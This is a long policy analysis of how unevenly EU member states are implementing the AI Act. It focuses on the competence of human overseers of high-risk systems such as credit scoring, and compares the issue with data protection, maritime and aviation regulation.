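The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gave governments until 17 February 2024 to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator with powers to investigate and fine. In May 2025 the Commission referred five countries to the Court of Justice. Poland had not appointed a coordinator. The Czech Republic, Cyprus, Portugal and Spain had each named one but had not given it the necessary powers. None of the five had set the required penalties. The delay did less harm than it might have because the Commission itself supervises the largest platforms.

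The Data Governance Act covers, among other things, companies that act as intermediaries for sharing data. Governments had to name the authorities responsible for it by September 2023. In May 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 18 member states, and that December it sent reasoned opinions to ten, so the number of late countries fell quickly once the Commission acted. These cases concern missing authorities and powers, and it is too early to tell from them whether the authorities have enough experts or interpret the rules in the same way.

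Rules on penalties can be late even in a field with experienced supervisors. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to protect themselves against failures of their computer systems. It has applied since January 2025, and governments had to notify their rules on penalties and supervisory powers by the same month. In July 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against Spain, France and Latvia because they had not notified all of these rules.

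Some delays last much longer. In the same month, the Commission opened proceedings against Bulgaria for failings that included not designating an authority under a regulation on chemicals for home-made explosives, although the regulation has applied since 2021. In November 2026 it sent formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not fully designating or notifying authorities under the EU's deforestation law, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The deadline was December 2023. Bulgaria and Greece are also among the countries that had not designated an AI authority by June 2026.

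### Is early unevenness just a passing phase?

There is a good case that the gaps in the Commission's 2026 list of AI authorities are weak evidence of how well the AI Act will work in 2030. Every country eventually passed a law under the first network security directive, and the number of countries without one under NIS2 fell from 23 to four in less than two years. Even Slovenia eventually passed the national law that let its authority impose GDPR fines, though only in December 2022. Data protection authorities also have more staff and take more decisions than they did in 2020.

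This is convincing about delay, because a missing law or authority is easy to see, the Commission can take the government to court, and the problem ends once the government acts. But delay does harm while it lasts. Slovenia's authority issued no GDPR fines for more than four years, and ending the delay did not undo the harm to people whose data companies misused in that time.

The argument is weaker for resources. Data protection budgets grew, but so did complaints, cross-border cases and the number of technologies an investigator has to understand, so an authority can hire every year and still be short of experts. AI supervisors are likely to face an extreme version of this shortage, because AI systems change faster than a public body can usually fill a post.

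It is least convincing for differences in interpretation. The EU has had data protection law since 1995 and a single regulation since 2018, with a board that can overrule national authorities, yet interpretation was still the main complaint in 2024. Authorities and courts settle some questions over time, but new uses of data raise others. In network security, countries became more consistent about which organisations to cover mainly because the legislators made most of that decision for them.

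Some of those national differences may have been justified. A country with many small clinics may have good reason to set a lower threshold for essential health services than one with a few large hospitals. But under the first directive, nobody could tell which differences were reasonable and which were arbitrary.

### Which pattern fits the AI Act?

Governments are appointing authorities and setting penalties under the AI Act much as they did under the Digital Services Act and the Data Governance Act. Most missed the deadline, and some have named a body without giving it full powers. If the pattern holds, nearly every country will have a working authority within a few years, though perhaps not by December 2027.

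The first network security directive is the closest match for how national authorities judge competence under the AI Act. The Act's "necessary competence" is as open to interpretation as the directive's "significant disruptive effects" was, so national authorities can lawfully interpret it differently. Many governments have again divided the work among sector regulators. The comparison is not exact, because the AI Act lists the high-risk uses itself. Countries should therefore broadly agree that a bank's credit-scoring system is covered, but they are more likely to disagree about what the bank's loan officer has to know.

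The GDPR is the better guide to resources, but it has two safeguards against differing interpretations that the AI Act lacks for overseers. The first is compulsory cooperation in cross-border cases, which Marcelin contrasts with the AI Act, where researchers describe the AI Board's role as advisory and coordinating. The AI Board cannot tell a national authority that it has accepted too little training. The second is people's right to have their complaints handled and to go to court if they are not, which regularly brings disputed questions before judges. Under the AI Act, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

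AI authorities will be freer than data protection authorities to choose whom they inspect, so they could assign their few experts to the most dangerous systems. Supervision of deployers also doesn't depend on a single lead authority, so a poorly staffed regulator in one country will mostly harm people there instead of delaying cases across Europe. But a bank with branches in five countries could have to satisfy five authorities with different standards for what makes an overseer competent.

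These differences could also stay hidden longer than they did in network security. The first directive required governments to report their services, thresholds and numbers of operators, and these reports showed the Commission within about a year that the totals were inconsistent between countries. The AI Act requires governments to report their authorities' resources and the fines they impose, but not the level of competence their inspectors accept.

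## What does uneven competence do to oversight decisions?

Incompetent overseers can miss an AI system's errors and also overrule its correct recommendations. If they overrule correct recommendations often enough, people would be better off with no oversight. Where overseers' competence differs between countries, oversight can therefore improve the same system's treatment of people in one country and worsen it in another.

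### From a national authority to a single loan

A hypothetical bank operates in a country where nobody at the financial supervisor understands credit-scoring models and the government offers banks little help with training. The bank finds that inspectors accept an attendance list as proof of training, so it buys a one-hour online course. Its loan officer finishes the course without having seen the model make a mistake. When a broken data feed leads the model to refuse a self-employed applicant, she confirms the refusal, and he goes without the loan or borrows elsewhere at a higher rate. The next day, she remembers being taught to be wary, overrides a correct score and turns down another applicant.

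The evidence is stronger for some steps in this argument than for others. Nobody has measured whether banks train overseers less where supervision is weak, because the duty to appoint competent overseers does not apply yet, though experience with the pesticide rules suggests that people comply best with what inspectors check. Experiments only partly support the link between training and performance, since practice on a system's errors seems to help more than a general course.

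Banks can also have competent overseers where national requirements are weak. A multinational may use one demanding course in every country, and a careful bank may test its overseers even if nobody requires it. Competence could well differ more between banks in one country than between the averages of two countries. Weak supervision matters most at the worst banks, because outsiders are unlikely to notice an incompetent team there.

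The applicant will probably not notice either. Article 26(11) of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires the bank to tell him that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about him, but not who oversaw the system or how often that person is wrong.

### When does an overseer help?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer's success at catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether she is able to identify them, and whether her interventions work. They also warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Four quantities are enough to turn this into arithmetic:

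- **e** is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- **d** is the chance that the overseer spots a wrong recommendation.
- **a** is the chance that she can act on what she has spotted. Without the power to intervene, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out, she may be unable to correct an output.
- **f** is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides.

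For each recommendation, she removes e·d·a errors on average and adds (1 − e)·f. She reduces the total number of errors only if:

e·d·a > (1 − e)·f

The following example uses invented numbers. The same credit-scoring system makes 10,000 recommendations in each of two countries, and 5% of them are wrong. A well-trained team oversees it in one country and a poorly trained team in the other.

| | Well-trained team | Poorly trained team |
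|---|---|---|
| Chance of spotting an error (d) | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of being able to act (a) | 90% | 90% |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overridden (f) | 2% | 5% |
| Errors made by the system | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the team corrects | 270 | 135 |
| Errors the team adds | 190 | 475 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 420 | 840 |

The well-trained team cuts the number of errors from 500 to 420, while the poorly trained team raises it to 840. Applicants in the poorly trained team's country therefore face twice as many wrong decisions as applicants in the other country, even though both teams use the same software.

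Most of the damage comes from wrong overrides, because there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. Even if the poorly trained team spotted every error, it would correct 450 and add 475, slightly worse than no oversight. A loan officer who confirmed everything without reading it would leave 500 errors, far fewer than a conscientious colleague who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones would leave. Training that makes people more suspicious but no better at judging recommendations could therefore do harm.

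The well-trained team overrides the system 460 times and is right 59% of the time, while the poorly trained team overrides it 610 times and is right only 22% of the time. The bank's logs would show how many overrides each team made but not which were right, so an inspector could easily conclude that the poorly trained team was more vigilant.

Real teams could be much better or worse than these. The lung pathologists described earlier rarely adopted their model's errors, whereas the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against the AI's clear favourite.

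It is also possible to improve f without improving d. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. When the model was right, people who saw its two leading answers scored 17 percentage points higher than people who did not. When it was wrong, seeing them made no significant difference, and people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answer more often than not. A bank that measured only average accuracy might see an improvement and wrongly conclude that its overseers had become better at catching errors.

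The example treats all errors as equally harmful, which they are not. The poorly trained team would break even if each error it corrected were about 3.5 times as harmful as each error it added. This could happen in medicine, where missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It is less likely in lending, where both the system and the overseer can wrongly refuse a reliable borrower.

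Another assumption in the formula is that obstacles to acting, such as a manager who has to approve each override, block only good overrides. A manager would presumably block some bad ones too. If he blocked the same share of each, giving the overseer more authority would increase the help or harm she does without changing one into the other. Article 26(2) requires both authority and competence, and a bank that provided only authority could make its decisions worse.

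### What happens when the system improves?

If the provider then improves the model so that only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the model would make 100 errors on its own. The well-trained team, with the same skills as before, would correct 54 of them but wrongly override 198 correct recommendations. This would leave 244 errors, so the model with the team's oversight would now do worse than the model alone.

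To reduce the total number of errors, the better-trained team would have to wrongly override less than about 0.55% of correct recommendations, or roughly one in 183. The poorly trained team would have to stay below about 0.27%. At its current rate of 5%, the poorly trained team would turn 100 errors into 568.

In practice, the well-trained team would probably not keep overriding the system at the same rate. People tend to trust a better system more, which would lower f, but they may also check it less carefully, which would lower d. Bauer argues that people become less able to oversee a system when it works well. His paper is theoretical and he runs a compliance firm, but the claim fits what is known about automation bias. The errors that remain in a better model may also be the hardest to spot.

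An overseer can adapt by stepping in only when she is confident. If that reduced d to 40% and f to 0.3%, the well-trained team would correct 36 of the 100 errors and add about 30, a small net improvement. But she can't judge how confident she needs to be without knowing roughly how often the system is wrong. A loan officer who learned her habits on the old model, and never heard that the new one is five times as accurate, would keep overriding it too often.

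Gaube and colleagues distinguish "real-time" oversight, in which people check individual decisions, from "systemic" oversight, in which they follow a system's results over days or weeks and have it retrained or redesigned if something is wrong. For example, someone who notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled can report the fault without overruling any individual score. Systemic oversight avoids most wrong overrides and requires less knowledge of lending, but it requires more knowledge of statistics and may come too late for applicants already refused.

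The competence "necessary" under Article 26(2) therefore depends on how good the system is, and a software update can change it. Two national authorities could agree on a standard for loan officers in 2027 and find it out of date a year later.

### How can a provider design for overseers it has never met?

The provider of the scoring system has to decide how it will work before knowing who will oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must reduce the system's risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training "to be expected by the deployer" when doing so. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

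Because the Act sets no common level of competence, it is unclear how competent a provider should expect users to be. The right design can differ between teams. Suppose the company makes loan officers write a justification before every override, and this halves both right and wrong overrides. Errors fall from 840 to 670 in the country with the poorly trained team, but rise from 420 to 460 in the country with the well-trained team. The company can't know whether the feature will reduce errors unless it knows who will use it.

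If the provider let each bank choose whether to switch the feature on, a bank that did not know its team was weak would have no reason to choose the more restrictive setting. Testing would help only if the test users resembled the eventual overseers. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, but testing in real-world conditions is optional. A trial with the well-trained team would also not show what happens at the other bank.

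Weak overseers can also mislead a provider after the sale. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks using data from systems already in use, including data from deployers. The well-trained team spots 300 of the system's errors, while the poorly trained team spots 150 and wrongly disputes hundreds of correct recommendations. If the provider treated the poorly trained team's overrides as corrections and retrained the model on them, more than three-quarters of those training examples would be wrong. Poor oversight in one country could then make the system worse for applicants wherever it is used.

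Article 9 makes the provider responsible only for risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider cannot choose the bank's staff or give them more time for each application. If it designs the system sensibly for a competent overseer and the bank appoints someone who is not competent, the provider may still have done everything the Act requires of it, leaving only the bank's duty as deployer to protect the applicant.

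### Which country checks a bank that lends abroad?

So far, each team has dealt only with applicants in its own country, but a bank can review applications from several countries in one office. If it moved all reviews to the poorly trained team, applicants in the other country would face 840 errors instead of 420, even though their own authority was just as strict. Moving them all to the well-trained team would instead mean fewer errors, so centralising reviews is not necessarily bad.

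It can be hard to tell which authority should check such an office. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a bank's financial supervisor also checks its scoring system, unless the member state chooses another authority. A subsidiary's supervisor is normally in the subsidiary's own country. But EU banking law lets a bank open branches or lend online in other member states while its home authority remains its main supervisor.

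Article 74 does not specify what should happen when the overseers work in one country and the applicants live in another. A bank with branches in five countries might therefore deal mainly with the authority in its home country. If that authority accepts attendance lists as evidence of the overseers' competence, its low standards also affect borrowers in the other four countries.

Banks are unlikely to move their loan officers to avoid questions about AI training, because wages, taxes and the supply of suitable staff matter much more. A bank that moves the work to save money could still end up under weaker supervision. A recruitment agency that screens applicants online can move more easily, and it has no financial supervisor.

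Authorities can propose joint investigations under Article 74, with the AI Office helping to coordinate, when a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in two or more member states. A sound scoring system that one bank's staff oversee badly might not qualify, since the fault lies with the staff. For many banks, national supervisors should also report findings that may matter for the European Central Bank's prudential work, but this work concerns whether banks are financially sound, and a few hundred wrongly refused borrowers are unlikely to threaten a bank's finances.

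### Does Article 26(2) make up for a weaker Article 4?

Supporters of the 2026 amendment have a strong reply to worries about AI literacy, which is that Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, whatever happens to everyone else's training. This reply goes back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

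The reply is right about the law, and Article 26(2) is also the more useful duty. Competence and training affect d and f, and authority and support affect a, so a bank that fully complied would improve every part of the calculation that depends on its staff. It would be hard to argue that the poorly trained team has the "necessary" competence when its work leads to more errors than the system makes alone.

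The EU-level fine for breaching Article 26 is also serious. The limit is normally the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two, and the European Parliament and Council extended this concession to somewhat larger companies in 2026. A recruitment agency with a turnover of €600,000 could therefore be fined at most €18,000, which is still enough to matter to its owner.

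Article 26(2) will probably work best in banking. A recital of the AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows financial supervisors to include AI Act checks in their existing supervision of banks. During a routine visit, they could ask for a sample of overrides and judge whether the reasons make sense.

However, the duty leaves gaps beyond its restriction to high-risk systems, its start in December 2027 and the exemption for older systems. It covers only the people a deployer assigns to oversight, who may not be the ones using the system every day. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the two roles. In their hospital example, radiologists or emergency doctors use an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans, and a senior radiologist audits their decisions. If a bank similarly names one senior reviewer as its overseer, only Article 4 covers the loan officers who work with the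 scores.

The reviewer then depends on what her colleagues send her. If she catches 60% of the errors referred to her, but the loan officers refer only half of all errors, she catches 30% of the total, the same share as the poorly trained team. A weaker Article 4 can therefore make oversight worse even where the official overseer is excellent.

To fine the bank, an authority also has to show that the bank's overseers fell short of a standard the law does not set. Langer and colleagues see a particular problem in audits that rely on explanations given after the event. In such an audit, the bank with the poorly trained team could present its 610 overrides as proof that it takes oversight seriously.

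Largely the same national authorities will enforce both articles. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission listed delays in designating these authorities among the problems that could jeopardise the Act, yet it relied on Article 26(2) to protect people from high-risk systems. In recital 40 of the amendment, the legislators acknowledged a risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" between member states, which they hoped timely guidance and standards would reduce.

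A large maximum fine does not compensate for weak supervision. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. If the bank thought it had a one in a thousand chance of being caught in a given year, the expected fine would be at most €30,000 a year, probably less than the cost of a good training programme. These numbers are invented, and a bank might worry more about its reputation than the fine. But the maximum fine is the same across the EU, while the chance of being caught depends on the national authority's staff and expertise, which vary by country.

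Article 26(2) therefore answers the complaint that the amendment left high-risk systems without a binding training rule, but it does little about differences between countries. It should protect a borrower whose bank already has a knowledgeable supervisor, but it will do less for a job applicant whose recruitment agency has never been inspected, or for someone claiming benefits in Germany, where authorities cannot fine the welfare office.

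## What could make overseers' competence more even across countries?

Article 26(2) of the AI Act depends on national authorities that differ widely in expertise. In shipping and aviation, where poor training can kill people, the EU sends inspectors to check the national authorities. Maritime inspectors found hundreds of gaps, which were closed at modest cost, although nobody has shown that the inspections prevented accidents. Similar inspections for AI would need an agreed standard for the people who oversee it, which the EU does not yet have.

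### How the EU checks seafarers' training

In 1978 the world's shipping nations agreed minimum training standards for ships' crews in the STCW convention. The EU wrote them into law in 1994. National authorities approve the colleges and issue the certificates, and member states recognise each other's certificates for captains and officers. In 2015 about 47,600 such recognitions were in force, equal to about a quarter of the number of officers with EU certificates. A Danish shipping company that hires a Greek officer therefore relies on the Greek authorities to ensure that the officer was properly trained.

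The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) checks these authorities on the Commission's behalf. Its staff first study the national rules, then visit the administration and a sample of colleges to examine the teaching, procedures, staff and equipment, according to EMSA's *Visits to Member States concerning Standards for Seafarers*. EMSA usually reports within months. It visited Ireland in April 2024, for example, and sent its final report at the end of July, according to its *Chronological list of Visits to Member States* (2025).

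EMSA also inspects training outside the EU, because many officers on EU ships qualified there. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive 2008/106/EC on the minimum level of training* (2018) counted 443 problems that EMSA found in these countries between 2012 and 2016. In 350 of them, the country at least partly failed to meet the STCW standards, and the other 93 were weaknesses that might lead to a failure. The countries corrected 127 under voluntary plans and the other 316 after the Commission asked for more. Before central inspections began in 2005, most member states judged foreign training from documents alone.

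The evaluation gives no such count for member states, but it reports a significant fall in failures there too. The Commission informally raised seven suspected breaches of the main training directive with governments. Only one led to a formal infringement procedure, which ended after the government acted.

The Commission has a strong threat against countries outside the EU, because ships' officers lose access to EU ships if it stops recognising their country's certificates. It withdrew recognition from Georgia in 2010 and restored it in 2013. Manila Bulletin's *EU says PH seafarers education fails to meet standards* reported that the Commission also warned the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of officers, over its use of simulators, its on-board training and its monitoring of colleges. The Commission has no equivalent threat for AI. It can take a government to court, but it cannot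 bar a country's banks from using credit-scoring systems on the grounds that their overseers are badly trained.

Member states still disagreed over what their shared standard for ships' officers meant. Officers need relevant "seagoing service" to obtain or renew a certificate. Some member states interpreted this as service on the right type of ship, and others as the right duties on any ship, so an officer's chances of getting a certificate depended on which country issued it. Member states could also disagree over what "necessary competence" means in Article 26(2) of the AI Act.

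The evidence that these checks made shipping safer is also weak. The Commission could not tell whether better training had reduced accidents, because systematic accident data began only in 2011 and investigators can rarely trace an accident to someone's education. EMSA carried out the study behind the evaluation, so it was partly judging its own work. The evaluation reports that 86% of training institutions thought the central checks had improved their systems, but only seven seem to have answered.

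### What would similar visits cost for AI?

EMSA carried out 66 inspections outside the EU between 2005 and 2016, which took 1,272 working days on site. Each inspection required about 124 working days in total, including about 19 on site, roughly 60 for preparation and 45 for the Commission's follow-up. The Commission estimated that central inspections had saved member states around €13 million in total, but this assumes that each state would otherwise have sent its own inspectors, which most had never done.

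If a visit to a country's AI authorities took as much work, visiting all 27 member states every five years would take about 670 working days a year, or roughly three full-time posts. The true figure would be higher, because Ireland alone has 15 authorities and the inspectors would also have to visit a sample of deployers. But even five times as many posts would be less than half the number Germany's network regulator has for its AI work.

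Slowness is a bigger problem than cost. The European Maritime Safety Agency's second round of visits to member states was meant to take five years but lasted from 2014 to 2021. Decisions on whether to recognise a new non-EU country were legally due within 18 months but took from three to more than eight years. A bank could replace its scoring model several times in that period.

EMSA also had to inspect countries with few or no valid recognitions. In 2015, 17 of the recognised non-EU countries each had fewer than 100 across all member states, and Ecuador had none. An AI inspectorate would do better to choose which countries to inspect by the number of people affected by high-risk systems there.

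### What aviation adds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks how national aviation authorities apply the EU's common safety rules. In EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025), the chair of its management board calls for these checks to focus on the greatest risks, because the agency has to be more selective as resources become scarcer.

Responsibility for supervising an aviation company can also move from a national authority to EASA. In 2024 EASA took over two more air operator certificates, which airlines need to fly, and its first training organisation. A similar option would suit AI. A small country could hand over supervision of its most complex deployers, and a bank with branches in five countries could ask for a single supervisor. The AI Act has no such arrangement, so legislators would have to add one.

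EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, received 700 confidential safety reports in 2024. Inspectors of AI deployers could use such reports too, since a loan officer who oversees an AI system is well placed to judge whether her training prepared her for the work. The AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

The Commission would need new legislation to carry out compulsory inspections of national AI authorities, as EMSA does of maritime ones. But the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, provides for voluntary peer reviews between national authorities, although those most in need of review may be the least likely to take part. A Portuguese and a Finnish authority could begin by examining each other's last ten inspections of banks.

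### What the EU could do without inspectors

Most of the other options already have some legal basis, but few of them would bind a bank.

| Option | Legal basis | Who would pay | Would it bind a bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objectives from the AI Board | Article 4(3) | Commission and member states (little) | No |
| Practical examples | Article 4(2) | Commission (little) | No |
| Technical standard on human oversight | Article 40 | Standards bodies and the firms that take part | No, it addresses providers |
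| Tests on real tasks | No explicit duty; could serve as evidence for Article 26(2) | Mostly deployers | Only in so far as Article 26(2) requires it |
| Shared experts | Article 69 | The authority that asks for them | No, they advise the authority |
| Supervision by the AI Office | Article 75 | EU budget | Yes, but it reaches few deployers |

The AI Board's common objectives for AI literacy would take the least effort. In recital 8 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU also asked the Board to ensure regular exchange between governments and the Commission. Article 66 lets the Board make recommendations on any matter relevant to applying the Act consistently, so it could go beyond literacy and recommend that every authority ask banks for evidence that their overseers catch errors. An authority could ignore the recommendation, but it would then be departing from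 an agreed practice.

The Commission's practical examples could help firms that do not know where to start. They would be far more useful if each one included results, because without them a small firm cannot tell a course that works from one that only looks professional. An example might describe a bank's training for loan officers, how many faulty scores they missed before and after it, and what the bank then changed. Companies may not want to publish how often their staff miss errors, so the Commission would probably have to accept anonymous contributions.

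### A technical standard for human oversight

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 it was still a working draft and had not gone out for public comment (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). The two bodies aimed to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026, and decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote in the public comment stage.

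Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Providers therefore have a strong reason to use it, even though it is voluntary. But the draft concerns Articles 12 to 14, which address how a provider designs a system, so it will not specify how competent a bank's overseer must be under Article 26(2).

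The standard could still make competence more even across countries by requiring providers to supply practice material. The company that builds a credit-scoring model knows best how the model fails. If the company gave every customer the same set of faulty scores, with explanations, banks in Bulgaria and Germany that bought the model could train their loan officers on the same errors. This would also cost less than having each bank write its own exercises.

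Leaving such choices to standards bodies calls for caution. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, point out that large multinational companies do most of the standards work, because small firms, charities and academics can rarely spare experts for it. A company that sells AI systems has little reason to support a standard that makes training expensive for its customers. Standards bodies also charge for their documents. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, but the international standards bodies went to court in response.

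### Three tiers of competence

In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (August 2026), the think tank Interface tried to make the law more specific without prescribing a course. Its framework sorts workers into tiers by what they do with AI instead of by job title or seniority. Each tier includes everything in the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who | What they need | Evidence the employer keeps |
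|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All relevant staff and contractors | General awareness of AI, its risks and whom to tell about a problem | Record of awareness training |
| L1 | People whose job requires them to use an AI system | The system's limits, how to check its output and when to pass a problem on | Training records and written reasons for the choice of training |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee a high-risk system | Deep knowledge of that system | Documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

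In the bank, a marketing assistant who occasionally asks a chatbot for ideas belongs in L0, and moves to L1 once the chatbot becomes part of her job. The loan officer is in L2. Interface asks that people in L2 be able to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions and gradual changes in its behaviour, and detect bias, and that they know when and how to override it. They should also be able to distinguish a high-risk use from a prohibited one.

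L2 has two advantages over the wording of Article 26(2). First, it covers the people who operate a high-risk system as well as those who formally oversee it, so a bank could not give one senior reviewer thorough training and the loan officers who send her cases only a general course. Second, it links reassessment to changes in the system, so a bank that installed a new scoring model in March would not wait until December to check whether its staff understood it.

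The framework defines what competence covers but sets no minimum level. One bank's loan officers might catch 60% of faulty scores and another's only 30%, yet both banks could produce a documented assessment. Interface recognises part of this problem and recommends an EU benchmark for the content of each tier and a validated way to measure what people have learned. It also wants governments to agree on which national body is responsible for AI literacy.

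### Why not introduce a certificate?

Interface advises against certifying AI literacy for now, because a certificate could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. The AI literacy scales that have had some validation were built for students and the general population, not for people who oversee AI at work. If the EU introduced a certificate before anyone could measure the relevant skill, training companies would compete to offer the cheapest way to get one.

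Britain's AI Skills Hub already offers short courses that companies develop and assessors check against a national benchmark, and people who finish them earn a government-backed digital badge. A quality label for courses in the EU could work similarly. It would help a six-person recruitment agency, which cannot judge general courses itself, to avoid the worst ones. But the agency would learn almost nothing from the label about whether an employee can spot a mistake made by its own screening system. The label could also make oversight worse if it drew money away from practice on real systems.

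### Testing overseers on real tasks

Testing measures the skill directly. To limit the expense, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing overseers only if the checklist leaves doubt. An authority could also reserve tests for systems that affect the most people.

Such a test distinguishes strong overseers from weak ones more reliably when it contains more planted errors. Suppose the two invented teams from the previous section take a test with 20 planted errors and a pass mark of ten. A loan officer who catches 60% of errors would pass about 87% of the time, and one who catches 30% would pass about 5% of the time. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 23, the test would misjudge fewer than 2% of either group. Fifty faulty applications are manageable for a bank that handles thousands, particularly if it spreads them over several months.

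The test also has to count how often an overseer overrides correct scores, because someone who overrode every score would catch all the planted errors. This requires far more cases. The well-trained loan officers wrongly override 2% of correct scores and the poorly trained ones 5%. If the test included 100 correct scores and allowed three wrong overrides, a poorly trained loan officer would still pass about a quarter of the time. A reliable comparison needs several hundred correct scores, or results for the whole team. A small recruitment agency may not make that many decisions in a year.

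Some errors are also hard to plant in a test. A bank can enter a false income for an applicant and know that the resulting score is wrong. Unfairness is harder to plant because, as Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. They suggest that overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning, which a count of missed errors would hardly measure. Planting errors would therefore test whether a loan officer notices faults, but would be a weaker test of whether she protects applicants from discrimination.

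### Sharing experts

Small authorities do not need to employ every kind of specialist, because Article 69 lets them call on the EU's scientific panel of AI experts. The 2026 amendment simplified the fees, so a government pays the experts no more than the Commission would.

The panel's main job is to advise on general-purpose AI models. Someone who can assess the dangers of a large language model may know little about lending or about designing a test of human attention. Langer and colleagues want people with backgrounds in psychology and human–computer interaction to help check oversight. The Commission could look for such people when it next selects experts.

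National accreditation bodies, which check the organisations that test and certify products, have a similar problem. Their European association, European Accreditation, acknowledges that its members differ in their ability to deal with new sectors, and calls on them to share expertise, resources and assessors. Countries could similarly share a pool of assessors for AI oversight. This would help authorities that know they lack expertise, but an authority satisfied with attendance lists would have no reason to use it.

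### Why the AI Office reaches few deployers

A single supervisor would remove many differences between national authorities, and the EU already has one in the AI Office. But the AI Office has power only over deployers in the same corporate group as the AI system's provider, so a bank that buys its scoring system from an outside company stays under its national supervisor.

National authorities can ask the Office to act on a system it supervises, and the Office should tell them within four months whether it will. This helps if a widely used assistant is faulty, but not if a bank in one country assigns untrained people to oversee a system that works properly.

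The legislators could extend the Office's powers, but the Office would then have to judge the work of loan officers, recruiters and welfare officials in 27 countries and many languages. National supervisors already know their local banks and labour markets. A more realistic extension would let the Office take over supervision of a deployer at a national authority's request, as EASA can with an airline.

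### The case for letting countries differ

The best argument for national variation is that people in Romania and the Netherlands, for example, start with very different digital skills. A welfare office's legal duties also differ between countries, so the same override may be lawful in one but not another. A single European course would have to leave out much of what an overseer needs to know.

A uniform syllabus can go out of date, as shipping shows. In research for the EU-funded SkillSea project, more than half of seafarers thought that the STCW standards left out important topics, and a third considered current training "overburdened with obsolete knowledge", according to *Radical changes required to future-proof training and education of maritime professionals* by the ETF, a federation of transport workers' unions. The EU was also slow to adopt changes to the STCW convention because,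 at the time of the 2018 evaluation, each one required amending the directive. A fixed AI syllabus would go out of date faster, and employers might keep paying for it because the law required it. EU driver training carries a similar risk, since drivers can meet its minimum hours without passing a test.

Countries can also learn from their differences. The political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin have argued that much of the EU works best as a series of experiments. In their account, governments and EU institutions agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. National bodies then pursue the goals in their own way, report their results and have to justify them to their peers. Everyone revises the goals and methods based on what worked. If Spain trained overseers with simulations and Finland with supervised practice, both countries could learn which method led overseers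 to miss fewer errors.

Lewis and colleagues apply a similar idea to the AI Act. They argue that regulators and companies still know so little about AI risks that the Act should at first serve as a framework for learning, with open data so that results can spread. But they find it unclear how authorities would coordinate across the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Product safety authorities already have European groups for their own sectors. The AI Board has a subgroup for market surveillance, but it covers every use of AI and may have little time for any one kind of overseer, such as loan officers.

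These arguments justify training overseers differently in each country, but not accepting more missed errors in one country than in another, because a wrongly refused loan does much the same harm in Bucharest as in Copenhagen. Common tests would let each country choose training that suits local conditions and still show which country's borrowers were worse protected. They would also give governments a record of one another's results to learn from, which is part of Sabel and Zeitlin's model but mostly missing from the AI Act.

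### What would countries have to report?

Governments report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff, which tells other countries nothing about how well overseers perform. For a useful comparison, authorities would need at least the following from a sample of deployers:

- **The training:** what kind it was, how long it took and whether people practised on the system's own errors.
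- **The results:** how many planted errors the overseers caught, how many correct outputs they wrongly overrode and how many cases they saw.
- **The system:** which version they oversaw and roughly how often it is wrong.
- **The inspection:** what evidence of competence the authority accepted or rejected.

In shipping, member states must report how many certificates they recognise but not how many they refuse. The Commission therefore learned of refusals only when seafarers complained, and did not know how common they were. If AI authorities reported only the deployers they had approved, their reports would not show which authorities were strict and which were careless.

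Deployers would also be tempted to plant obvious errors if they knew their results would be compared. Authorities could limit this by giving all banks that use the same model a common set of test cases, and by replacing the cases before they become familiar. Authorities would need results only for whole teams, not for individual employees.

Aviation security offers a model for publishing the findings. The European Commission must report every year to Parliament, the Council and the member states on how aviation security rules are working. Its *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) is one such report. The Commission's *Annexes to the 2025 Annual Report* (2026) list its own inspections of authorities and airports by country, including 24 in Belgium and 12 in Estonia since 2004. A similar report on AI oversight could begin with credit scoring, because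 financial supervisors already visit banks and many banks make enough decisions to produce meaningful statistics.
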